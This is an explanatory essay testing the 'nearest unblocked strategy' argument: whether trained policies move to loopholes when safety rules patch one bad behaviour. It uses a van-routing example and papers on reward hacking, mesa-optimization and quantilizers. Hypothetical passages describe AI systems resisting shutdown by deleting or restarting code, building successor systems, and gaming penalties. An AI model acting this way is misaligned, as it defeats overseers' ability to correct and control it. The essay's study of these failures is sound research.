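# Do Learned Policies Seek Out the Gaps in Their Safety Rules?

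## What does the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument claim, and what does it assume?

The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. According to the argument, when designers forbid one bad option to an agent that looks for the best-scoring course of action, the agent tends to move to the most similar bad option that the prohibition misses. If they forbid that one too, the agent moves to another. The fullest statement of the argument is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's index lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, as the article's editor.

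If the argument is right, no list of prohibitions will make a capable system safe. But it describes an idealized agent that picks whatever does best by some criterion. Present-day AI systems are trained, and training may or may not produce anything that behaves like that agent.

Developers train such a system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable parameters. As the network acts or answers, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters so that its outputs do better by some measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, a number that a program or a human grader assigns to what the system did. A penalty is a deduction from the reward for a particular kind of behaviour. Training produces a learned policy, the rule by which the system turns what it observes into actions.

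Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they optimize a proxy score instead. They usually add a specification, a fixed statement of what the system must not do, which can be a penalty, a filter or a written rule. A gap is an option that the specification permits but the designers would reject. A patch is a change to the specification that forbids one bad option the designers have observed.

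### The story and its general form

Arbital makes the case with a story. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it does pleasant things, such as organizing files, telling jokes and helping landladies with the garbage. They improve it and add computing power. As it comes to understand the world better, it finds new options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers catch the plan in time and penalize the AI 100 points whenever it gives people heroin. A slightly smarter version turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the current schedule of prohibited substances, and the AI considers inventing one that isn't listed. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and the AI plans to use a separate machine, then paid human helpers, then an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage,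 and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and its next plan is to alter human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The story assumes favorable conditions for the programmers, who see every plan before the AI carries it out and can still rewrite the goal. Arbital concedes that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, never deceived them and let them correct it, but advises against relying on that.

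The general form runs in rounds. Let Uᵢ stand for the AI's preferences in round i, a function that gives every available option a number. The option with the highest number is the optimum, Xᵢ, and the humans find it bad. They devise a penalty Pᵢ to exclude the bad region and add it to the preferences:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is a large negative number for the options it covers and zero for the rest. The AI's new optimum, Xᵢ*, looks acceptable. The AI then becomes more capable and gains many more options. Under the same Uᵢ₊₁, the optimum shifts to Xᵢ₊₁, which is similar to Xᵢ but differs just enough that Pᵢ doesn't cover it.

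The agent's preferences stay the same between the good behaviour and the relapse, but its set of options grows. For a strict maximizer, the relapse must be a new option, since otherwise the agent would already have preferred it to Xᵢ*. So if the agent behaves well for a while after a patch, the programmers can infer that the old set of options held no better-scoring gap, but they learn nothing about the options that the next improvement will add. Arbital's *Patch resistance* therefore predicts that a system that people had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

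### A delivery agent

In an invented example that illustrates the mechanism, an agent has five options for getting a van to its destination. Each option has a score, a harm and a base probability. The score is what the agent's criterion counts, mainly speed. The harm is what the designers care about but the score leaves out, here the danger to children at a school. The base probability is how often a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, would pick the option.

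| Option | Score | Harm | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: school street | 10 | 8 | 0.05 |
| A′: the school's staff lane | 9.5 | 8 | 0.01 |
| B: main road | 7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C: ring road | 6 | 0 | 0.34 |
| D: ask the dispatcher | 4 | 0 | 0.10 |

The designers see the van on the school street and forbid that route. Their rule covers the street but not the staff lane, which is just as dangerous. An agent that picks the highest-scoring permitted option now chooses among scores of 9.5, 7, 6 and 4, so it sends the van down the staff lane, which scores 9.5. Its score falls by half a point, but the harm stays at 8, so the rule has not made the children any safer.

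This agent is a gap-seeking optimizer, meaning a system that compares the remaining options by how well they serve its criterion, and so moves to a gap when a rule blocks a better-scoring option. The harm column doesn't affect its choice. Neither does the base probability, which is why it ends up on the route that human drivers take least.

Arbital's story includes a period when the problem seems solved. The same thing happens here if the agent's map does not yet show the staff lane. The van takes the main road and the designers conclude that the rule worked, but the problem returns when the map is next updated.

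### How near is "nearest"?

The maximizer chose A′ because A′ scored 9.5, and its procedure doesn't consider nearness. If the staff lane had been slow and scored 6.5, the same agent would have taken the main road and the rule would have worked. The "nearest" part of the argument therefore also assumes that options similar to a high-scoring option tend to score high too.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that a behaviour the system attempted before it was banned probably had high value by the system's criterion, and that other high-value behaviours are likely to lie close to it. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase because it is hurrying. When the designers forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and after further bans it moves on to red and mauve-turquoise ones. The premise is plausible here because the rule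 mentions colour, which doesn't affect the robot's speed. But this is only a tendency, and a designer can escape it if the nearby behaviours happen to score low.

An early case with a real program partly supports the argument. Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program of the same name that he used to design fleets for a tournament of Traveller TCS, a war game. EURISKO altered designs, ran simulated battles between them and drew general rules from the winners. Most of its rivals in 1981 entered about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small missile weapons, including one tiny ship that no normal opponent could hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs and began again. The fleet won. The organizers then prohibited repairs and made other rule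 changes, and in 1982 EURISKO produced a fleet that won under the new rules.

So the organizers patched the specification, and the continued search found another gap. But the second fleet was more than a minimal adjustment of the first, since most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. The program carried over more abstract lessons, in particular a heuristic of choosing designs that are nearly but not quite extreme. It chose whatever design now scored best, however different that was from the earlier one. Lenat also contributed a lot to the result. He reviewed the runs about every twelve hours, threw out heuristics he thought invalid, and credits the win roughly 60% to himself and 40% to the program.

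The argument's name refers to the stronger of two claims. The weaker claim is that a search which loses its best option will find some other gap, and that alone is enough to worry a designer. The stronger claim is that the next gap will resemble the last. That resemblance would, if anything, make the problem less worrying, because designers would know where to look.

### Three preconditions

Arbital predicts that the problem will recur under three conditions. One is that the AI is a consequentialist, or runs some other search that, when X is unavailable, may find a similar X′ that meets the criterion that favored X. Arbital defines a consequentialist as a system that foresees the consequences of actions, prefers some outcomes to others, and outputs actions that lead to the preferred ones. The condition is broad enough to also cover searches that nobody would call agents.

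Another condition is that the search covers a rich domain. According to the entry *rich domain*, a domain is rich relative to human intelligence when its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and when its known mechanics do not let them easily rule events out. Tic-tac-toe as a pure game is not rich, because if an agent may not play the centre, its designers can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same strategic purpose. A chess game across a real table is rich, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win one that have little to do with chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching the pieces while nobody is looking.

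The table of routes is a poor domain by this standard. Once the designers also forbid the staff lane, the best permitted option is the main road, which causes no harm, so two patches are enough. The argument assumes a world where the designers can never list every route, and where the agent might cut through the car park next door or pay a courier to take the school street on its behalf.

The remaining condition is that the AI has no exact identification of what its designers value. A chess program does have one, because the rules define which final positions are wins, so its programmers don't have to keep patching their definition of good play. According to Arbital, such a definition is out of reach for human values. It gives the example of "poisonous", a short word covering a set of possible molecules that takes a long description to specify. "Low-value" is similar. If an agent had the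 full concept, its designers could just tell it to "do X, but not low-value X". In the delivery case, they would subtract the harm from the score. The school street would then be worth 2, the staff lane 1.5 and the main road 7, and the agent would take the main road without any rule.

*Patch resistance* adds a problem that does not depend on values being complicated. Some actions, such as avoiding shutdown, serve almost any goal. For example, programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes the code. They penalize deletion, and it writes a function that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalize running after a shutdown, and it builds a second system to pursue its goals while it is technically off. Although being off is a simple concept, the AI's goal still gives it a reason to avoid shutdown after each patch.

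Arbital gives an example that is important for learned systems, in which an early, incompetent chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons. The definition of winning is exact here, and neither edge is a good place for the queen. The program makes a similar error because the defect that caused the first one is still there. A patched system can therefore repeat nearly the same mistake without being much of an optimizer, and an observer who sees only the new mistake cannot conclude that the system was looking for a gap in its rules.

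The argument also assumes, though Arbital does not list this, that the prohibition covers only what it literally says. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that no one would understand a patch so narrowly, since a child whom Grandpa scolds for breaking a white vase does not conclude that breaking the other stock is allowed. The reply was that the vase patches only illustrate the point. Armstrong's remedy is to have the robot treat patches as examples and infer the rule behind them. He leaves open whether a system could infer a prohibition on imprisoning small children from examples like "don't vacuum the cat."

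Another commenter thought neural networks might do this by default, because training favours simple functions and "break no vases" is simpler than a rule with exceptions by colour. A further reply noted that this holds only if the interpretation the designers want is also the simpler one. If people give reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is very simple but is the wrong lesson. These points weaken the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument when a system learns its prohibitions from examples, but not when the prohibition is a filter outside the system, because the filter's boundary stays where its designers set it.

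Arbital cites how people respond to laws as evidence that such conditions produce the predicted behaviour in practice. When a government outlaws a profitable practice and those who profit expect no penalty as long as they keep the letter of the law, they very often switch to a similar practice that barely complies. Arbital admits that law-abiding humans are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, and it cites no particular statute. A more serious limit is that these people are deliberately looking for loopholes, so the example supports the claim that agents who search for gaps find them, but doesn't show whether training produces agents that search.

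### Christiano's reading and Yudkowsky's

That question came up in the comments on the Arbital article. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, found the article's concerns basically sensible but took them as a *reductio* of certain designs, above all an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. A system that maximizes X subject to an ad hoc penalty for some bad solutions looked "totally doomed" to him, so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He argued that designers who want to maximize something they cannot explicitly define will have to build a system that does not maximize anything explicitly defined. He added that researchers who are unconcerned about the problem may have the same thing in mind, because they do not expect sophisticated AI to consist of agents with explicitly represented goals.

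Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano really disagreed about whether the advanced agents that matter will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He expected Christiano to say no and cite approval agents, which do what their overseer would approve of instead of pursuing an outcome. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would also turn out to maximize something at some point once someone spelled out the architecture. He offered to amend the article to say that the problem arises from consequentialism or bounded maximizing, in a rich domain where programmers cannot hardcode values precisely.

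The amendment concedes that the argument depends on the system being a certain kind of agent. The two men agree about what follows if it is. They disagree about which kinds of systems people will build, though builders do not fully decide what kind of system training produces.

### Search by training and search by the policy

A learned policy complicates Yudkowsky's question, because the maximizing could happen in the training procedure or in the network it produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The procedure that trains a network fits this definition, since it searches through parameter settings, but the resulting network may not. A bottle cap, for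 example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, although the person who designed it did search. Evolution likewise produced both plants, which mostly carry out heuristics that selection produced, and humans, who plan. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer and a network that itself runs a search a mesa-optimizer.

Search by training means that the training process selects behaviours, while search by the policy means that the trained system compares options as it acts. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument can hold for either one and fail for the other.

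Suppose the delivery agent is a network, and its developers build the rule into training by deducting points for every trip on the school street. On one training trip in a hundred, the van strays into the staff lane. Those trips score 9.5, more than any other permitted route, so the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make them more frequent. Eventually the van takes the staff lane routinely. This can happen without the network ever comparing routes, because the training procedure reinforces the trips that score higher.

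Now suppose the developers train the network with the school street open and add the rule afterwards, as a filter that rejects that route. Training can no longer select anything, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a finished network's direct output no longer depends on the training objective. If the network plans by predicting how each remaining route would turn out and choosing by score, it will find the staff lane, and it could do so on its first day of use even if no training trip had ever gone there. If it has only a routine that used to end on the school street, it may propose the blocked route again, fall back on the main road, or stop.

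A system may use a gap in its safety rules because training found the gap or because the policy itself found it, and the two cases look alike from the outside. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether a system is an optimizer as a fact about its internal structure, not its outward behaviour. The difference still matters to developers, because a gap that training finds has already been used in training, where they have a chance of noticing it, while one that the policy finds may first appear in deployment.

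Each of the main objections to the argument replaces the pure score maximizer with a different agent choosing from the table of routes. One is an agent with roughly right goals, which might not be drawn to forbidden outcomes. Another is an agent that optimizes less hard, which might keep it out of the gaps. A third is a policy made of learned habits and values, which might not look for gaps.

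## Does an agent with roughly right goals feel any pull toward forbidden outcomes?

In Arbital's story, the AI keeps proposing drugs because they serve its goal well. An AI that cared about people in roughly the way its programmers do would never have proposed heroin, so a penalty for heroin would not change its behavior or give it a reason to move on to cocaine. The objection is that an agent loses nothing from a rule against things it would not choose anyway, so it has no motive to get around the rule.

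In optimization theory, a constraint is binding if the agent would choose something forbidden without it, and slack if the agent would behave the same either way. The shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which V*(b), the best value the agent can reach under a limit b, rises as b rises. Raising a speed limit from 50 to 51 benefits a driver who wants to do 70 but not one who wants to do 40, so the shadow price is zero for the slower driver. A ban on a street can't be relaxed gradually, so the equivalent quantity is the agent's best value without the ban minus its best value with it.

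For the delivery agent that counts only the score, the ban on the school street lowers the best available score from 10 to 7 as long as the staff lane is missing from its map. Once the lane appears, the ban lowers it only to 9.5. A rule can therefore cause only a small loss either because the agent doesn't want the forbidden thing or because it has found something almost as good, and we can't tell which from the size of the loss alone.

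The pull is the agent's value for the best gap minus its value for the best acceptable option, or zero if that difference is negative. For the agent that counts only the score, the pull of the staff lane is 9.5 − 7 = 2.5.

### How much concern for harm is enough?

Now give the agent some concern for the children at the school:

agent's value = score − w × harm

The designers' own weight is w = 1. An agent with w = 0 is the pure score maximizer.

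| w | School street | Staff lane | Main road | Choice with no rule | Choice under the ban | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 7 | school street | staff lane | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7 | school street | staff lane | 0.1 |
| 0.35 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 7 | school street | main road | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 7 | main road | main road | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 7 | main road | main road | 0 |

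The school street beats the main road only if 10 − 8w is more than 7, which requires w below 0.375. The staff lane beats the main road only if w is below 0.3125. An agent with w = 0.5 cares half as much about harm as its designers do, which is a large error, but it still takes the main road, as they would want. The ban doesn't change its choice, and it has no reason to use the gap.

Between the two thresholds, the patch works. An agent with w = 0.35 would take the school street without the rule, but with the rule in place it doesn't switch to the staff lane, because that lane is not quite fast enough to be worth the harm.

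### One more route

Now there is also an option E, a route straight across the school playground, with a score of 14 and a harm of 12, and no rule covers it. The agent with w = 0.5 values this route at 14 − 6 = 8, against 7 for the main road, so it drives across the playground, even though the designers value that route at 14 − 12 = 2.

The agent's goals are the same as before, and the ban on the school street is still slack because the agent still values that street at only 6. The objection is wrong to infer from this that no gap attracts the agent, because a slack rule is evidence only about the options it covers. The agent may be indifferent to every prohibited option and still prefer something terrible that nobody prohibited.

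Relative to the main road, a gap adds g to the score and h to the harm. An agent that gives harm a weight of w prefers the gap if g/h is greater than w, while the designers reject it if g/h is less than 1. The playground's ratio is 7/12, or about 0.58, so an agent with a weight of 0.5 prefers it, but one with a weight of 0.6 would not. Any agent with a weight below 1 will prefer gaps the designers reject when the ratio lies between its weight and 1.

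The size of the loss depends on how harmful the available options are. When the agent takes such a gap, the designers lose h − g, which is always less than (1 − w) × h. At w = 0.9, they lose less than 1.2 on a route with a harm of 12. To do serious damage, that agent would have to meet an option with very large harm and a score almost as large. Whether goals are roughly right therefore also depends on the options available, and the same goals may stop being roughly right when the map changes.

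### Close everywhere, or close almost everywhere

The objection does hold for one kind of closeness, where the agent's value for every option is within ε of the designers' value. The option the agent picks may be worth up to ε less to the designers than to the agent, and the option the designers would have picked may be worth up to ε more to them than to the agent. The designers therefore lose at most 2ε, however hard the agent optimizes and however many options it finds.

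Developers can't check an agent's values on every option, though, and can at best measure agreement on a sample. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that such agreement guarantees little. The paper models the world as a continuous, bounded space of states and assumes training ensures that, on a randomly sampled state, the agent's value differs from the human value by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, some agent passes this test and still drives human value to its minimum as its optimizing power grows without limit. The proof constructs such an agent by taking the human value function and adding a spike at the state humans like least. The spike is tall enough to make that state the agent's favourite, but so narrow that a random sample almost never lands on it.

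The simplest example has two trains, two switches and four settings. The agent and the humans assign the same values to three of the settings, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth setting makes the trains collide, and the agent values it at 1.0 while the humans value it at 0.

The theorem shows that a good test result cannot rule out a spiked function, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked function is not particularly natural, that they have no estimate of how often training would produce anything like it, and that under a strong test they expect the most natural candidates to be well aligned.

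A less contrived version of the problem arises when the agent's values agree well with the designers' values wherever people normally go. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward relative to a base policy, and lets the proxy and true reward differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. The same can happen in the delivery example. Over the human drivers' trips, using the probabilities from the original table of five routes, the w = 0.5 agent's values and the designers' values have a correlation of 0.73, and the average trip is worth about 6.06 to the designers. If no human driver ever crosses the playground, adding that route leaves the correlation at 0.73, but the agent switches to it even though it is worth only 2 to the designers, far less than the average human trip.

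### Goals that leave something out

When w = 0, the agent's goal does not include harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze this kind of error in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the user wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. The attributes all draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another.

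As long as some attribute omitted from the robot's goal is above its minimum, the robot can do better by its own standard. It can lower that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the goal mentions. So the optimization can settle only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or undesirable (formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set). Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, fully optimizing a fixed, incomplete goal eventually lowers the user's utility below any given level. The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care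 about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but put only two of these into the goal. Whichever two they choose, utility rises at first and then falls, and the system eventually does more harm than good.

An agent that omits harm is therefore pulled toward any gap that saves a second. But the theorem does not cover the agent with w = 0.5, which counts harm but gives it too little weight. The philosopher Sven Neth makes a similar complaint in *Against Proxy Optimization*. According to Cross and colleagues, he finds the result insightful but thinks it covers too few kinds of proxy, since a simplified goal may still be sensitive to everything that matters.

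Cross and colleagues also studied this case. They define a tradeoff proxy as a goal that rises with every attribute humans care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates, as the w = 0.5 agent does. Optimizing such a goal leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. They prove that, for a bounded set of possible states, every point on the frontier scores highest under some tradeoff proxy, including the point humans like least. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may still serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

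How bad things can get therefore depends on the frontier, and rules can change the frontier. The staff lane is not on the frontier of delivery routes at first, because the school street is faster and just as harmful. No agent that cares about both speed and harm would pick the lane. Banning the school street puts the lane on the frontier. An agent that gives some weight to everything its designers value can then have a reason to use the lane, if its weight on harm is low enough. This is probably the best version of the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument for agents with decent goals, because the patch itself can make the substitute worth choosing.

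Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which an incomplete goal is safe. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as, roughly, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the goal includes the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, and the robot wastes no resources, then small moves that advance the goal also increase the user's utility. The sensitivities change as the world changes, so the user has to issue a new goal. An incomplete goal can therefore be roughly right near the state the user chose it for. The guarantee fails if the robot moves faster than people can react, or interferes with their attempts to revise its goal.

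### Proxies that nobody can hack

Designers might hope for a proxy reward close enough to the true one that improving on the proxy never makes things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A policy that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for the most it can lose by skipping the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is truly worth more.

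Their central theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the contour lines of two linear functions cross, moving between some pair of nearby points is uphill for one function and downhill for the other. Only parallel contour lines avoid this. The result still holds among policies that do nearly as well as possible by the proxy, because that region still has volume. But for a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. The proofs assume finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

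The objection still stands, because a hackable goal need not produce any pull toward forbidden outcomes. Among the five original routes, the agent with w = 0.5 values the school street at 6 and asking the dispatcher at 4, while the designers value them at 2 and 4. Their rankings conflict, so the agent's goal is hackable, but it still takes the main road. Among the five definite routes, a goal is unhackable only if w is at least 0.75, whereas the staff lane's pull disappears at 0.3125. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

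Errors lower down the ranking matter when the better options disappear. Suppose roadworks close the main road and the ring road, and the ban on the school street still stands. The agent with w = 0.5 now scores the staff lane at 5.5 and asking the dispatcher at 4, so it takes the lane. The pull has risen from 0 to 1.5, although the map has no new routes and the agent is no more capable. In Arbital's story, the problem returns when the agent gains more options, but it can also return when good options run short.

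### Can the agent learn what the patches are for?

Armstrong's remedy is to have the agent treat patches as examples and infer the purpose behind them. In the delivery case, the agent would then treat a ban as evidence about w.

The bans give the agent only limited evidence about the designers' weight. When the designers ban the school street while the main road is open, they show that 10 − 8w is less than 7 for them, so their weight is above 0.375. Banning the staff lane shows only that it is above 0.3125, which the agent already knew. After these two patches, an agent that adopts the smallest weight consistent with them will settle just above 0.375, value the playground at about 9.5, and drive across it. A ban on the playground would have taught it more, but the designers have not thought of that. An agent that considered the whole range of possible weights would do better, because it would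 estimate that the playground might be worth 9.5, or 2, or less, and so have a good reason to ask the dispatcher first. Armstrong also leaves open whether a system that learns from patches might learn to manipulate the people who issue them.

Here w is a single number, but Arbital argues from the complexity of value that the space of bad options has a great many dimensions, so any set of examples people could label would probably leave some of them uncovered. The problem would then return each time the range of options widened. Arbital prefers AIs that work within categories of approved strategies to AIs that may consider anything not on a blacklist.

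Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a formal argument to similar effect. They grant that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they have identified it, and locate the difficulty in the number of possible failures. Their theorem concerns a fixed objective that scores outcomes, and an agent capable enough to maximize it. If the result is to be safe, the objective must contain at least this much information about what the designers want:

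information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has of being able to bring about any single outcome, where each outcome's chance is averaged over the environments the agent might be in. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because any given safe outcome may be out of reach, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

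For an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of them. But the bound depends heavily on its inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary objective that achieves 0.01, and a p of one in a million, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The bound would be prohibitive only if safe outcomes were astronomically rare or each one were extremely hard to reach.

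The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, which rules out the generalization that Armstrong's proposal depends on. The paper acknowledges this limitation and extends the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, where the agent generalizes perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. It argues that the requirement would still be very large, but this argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A group as broad as "the van arrives and nobody gets hurt" would nearly always contain an outcome the agent could achieve, and then 1/p would be close to 1. The reply from complexity therefore holds against an agent that memorizes verdicts, but is much less secure against one that forms broad concepts of harm.

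*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a more encouraging result for this approach. It uses feedback to repair a proxy reward, and proves that the optimal policy under the repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. This is a lower standard than unhackability. If the reference policy is ordinary human driving, the standard rules out the playground route, which has a true reward of 2, but permits any mixture of routes with an average true reward of at least 6.06.

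### Values that steer the search

So far, this report has treated the agent as something that scores each option with a value function and picks the highest. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks this picture misleads people about what imperfect values do. On his account, a value is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. A person who values candy has many small dispositions to notice it, plan for it and reach for it, and would still value candy if a few of them vanished. These dispositions direct the person's search for options, but nothing in the person searches for the input that would activate them most strongly, so they don't have to be robust to that kind of search.

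Turner contrasts two ways a mother might get her son to take school seriously. If the boy cares about her judging that he works hard, any plan that fools her is a success for him, so her judgment has to be right about every plan he can imagine. He gains nothing by fooling anyone, himself included, if he cares about working hard. Turner adds that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking would take precautions against the optimizer's curse. An agent that scores plans with an imperfect estimate and picks the top one will tend to pick a plan it has overestimated, and the problem worsens as the number of plans grows. If the agent cares about the real result, it has a reason to avoid searching in ways that make the curse severe.

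This helps when the agent has misjudged the harm, but not when it gives harm too little weight. Take a delivery agent with w = 1 that wrongly believes the playground is empty and estimates the harm at 2. It values the route at 12 when the true figure is 2. Taking the route would be a terrible mistake by its own standard, so if it knows that its estimates are poor away from roads, it will check. Turner's argument works well here. The agent with w = 0.5 knows there are children on the playground, estimates the harm correctly at 12, and still values the route at 8, so more reflection would only confirm its choice.

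Turner has considered a reply of this kind, that from the human point of view such an agent is looking for differences between its values and ours. He answers that this would not be the optimizer's curse, and that a child who likes mocha is not searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. Both points are fair, but a difference can matter without the agent looking for it, if the agent meets an option where that difference determines its choice. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model accepts changes that improve its score on its goal and reduce the attributes the goal omits, also without searching for flaws in the goal. Turner accepts that a superintelligent agent would be fatal if it primarily valued something irrelevant to people. His argument removes the requirement that values withstand a search for their own errors, but they still need roughly the right content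 in the situations the agent will face.

### Which errors leave a pull?

Errors in an agent's goal create a serious pull toward forbidden outcomes unless they stay small on every available option, or the agent can detect them and would itself regard them as mistakes. If the goal gives something too little weight, there is no pull until an option offers enough gain per unit of harm, or until the good options run out. If the goal omits something entirely, there is a pull wherever the agent can gain anything at its expense.

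A reward error that looks small can still change which policy is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment with a final goal worth a reward of M and an intermediate state that is useful for reaching it. The proxy reward is correct everywhere, except that it also grants M/20 for being in the intermediate state. The best policy under the proxy is to stay in that state permanently, because pursuing the final goal commits the agent to long stretches in an ordinary state, which brings its average reward below M/20. The error is small compared with M but large compared with the average reward the agent can earn by pursuing the goal, so the 2ε bound gives no protection. A delivery agent that gets a small reward for having a full tank might likewise stay at a filling station, and if the designers forbade that station, it could use another.

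For the remaining errors, much depends on which options become available as the agent grows more capable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results for a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error, when an optimizer selects only the options with the highest proxy scores. Strong selection remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong selection becomes useless and then harmful. For the agent with w = 0.5, the error on each route is half the harm. Its choices will get better by the designers' standard if new maps mostly add fast roads that endanger nobody, but worse if they mostly add shortcuts through places where people are, even though its goals stay the same and it never breaks a rule.

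## Does optimizing less hard keep an agent out of the gaps?

The agents considered so far differ in what they value, but each picks the option it values most. Mild optimization is the general name for designs that deliberately optimize less hard than this. Designers hope that gaps lie mainly among the extreme options, so that an agent that doesn't push for those options will seldom end up in a gap.

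### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold. Once the designers have banned the school street, a delivery agent with a threshold of 6 will accept the staff lane, the main road or the ring road. The definition doesn't specify how it chooses among them. If it picks each with equal probability, it takes the staff lane on a third of its trips, while human drivers take it on about 1% of theirs. If it samples routes at the rates human drivers use them and takes the first acceptable one, it uses the lane on about 1.2% of trips. With a threshold of 8, only the lane qualifies, so the satisficer always takes it, as a maximizer would.

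A satisficer may also have a reason to stop optimizing mildly. Maximizing is a very reliable way to reach a threshold, so a satisficer will usually accept a plan to build a maximizer or become one. Armstrong made this objection in a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*.

A modest target also doesn't prevent conflict with people. An agent that only has to deliver one parcel by noon still fails if the dispatcher recalls the van at eleven. If the agent must reach a 99% chance of delivery and recalls are common, it can do so only by making a recall less likely.

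The same index lists 2023 work by Jobst Heitzig and others on aspiration-based agents. Such an agent tries to meet a target for its expected score rather than exceed it. Many plans usually meet the target, so the designers can select among them by separate safety criteria, such as how little power a plan gives the agent. This is better than choosing at random when unsafe plans are common. But a safety criterion is another proxy, and an agent that picks the best-scoring plan on it is maximizing again. If the criterion for the van is to pass as few pedestrians on public roads as possible, the staff lane may look like the safest route because it isn't a public road and pedestrians there aren't counted.

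### The quantilizer and its bound

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design that does specify how to choose among the good options. A q-quantilizer ranks the options by expected score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the probability in a base distribution, such as the human drivers' base probabilities, and draws from that fraction at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's paper, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it always takes the best option that the base distribution ever produces.

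The appeal of the design is a guarantee with a short proof. Let p(a) be the base probability of option a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. An option inside the top fraction keeps its share of a pool that has shrunk to size q, so its probability becomes p(a)/q. An option outside the top fraction drops to zero, and one that straddles the edge ends up somewhere between. So for every option,

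Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The designers don't need to know what the cost is. They also don't need to trust the ranking, because the inequality holds however the agent orders its options. Among all strategies that never multiply an option's probability by more than 1/q, the quantilizer also gets the highest expected score, because it multiplies the probabilities of the best-scoring options by the full 1/q.

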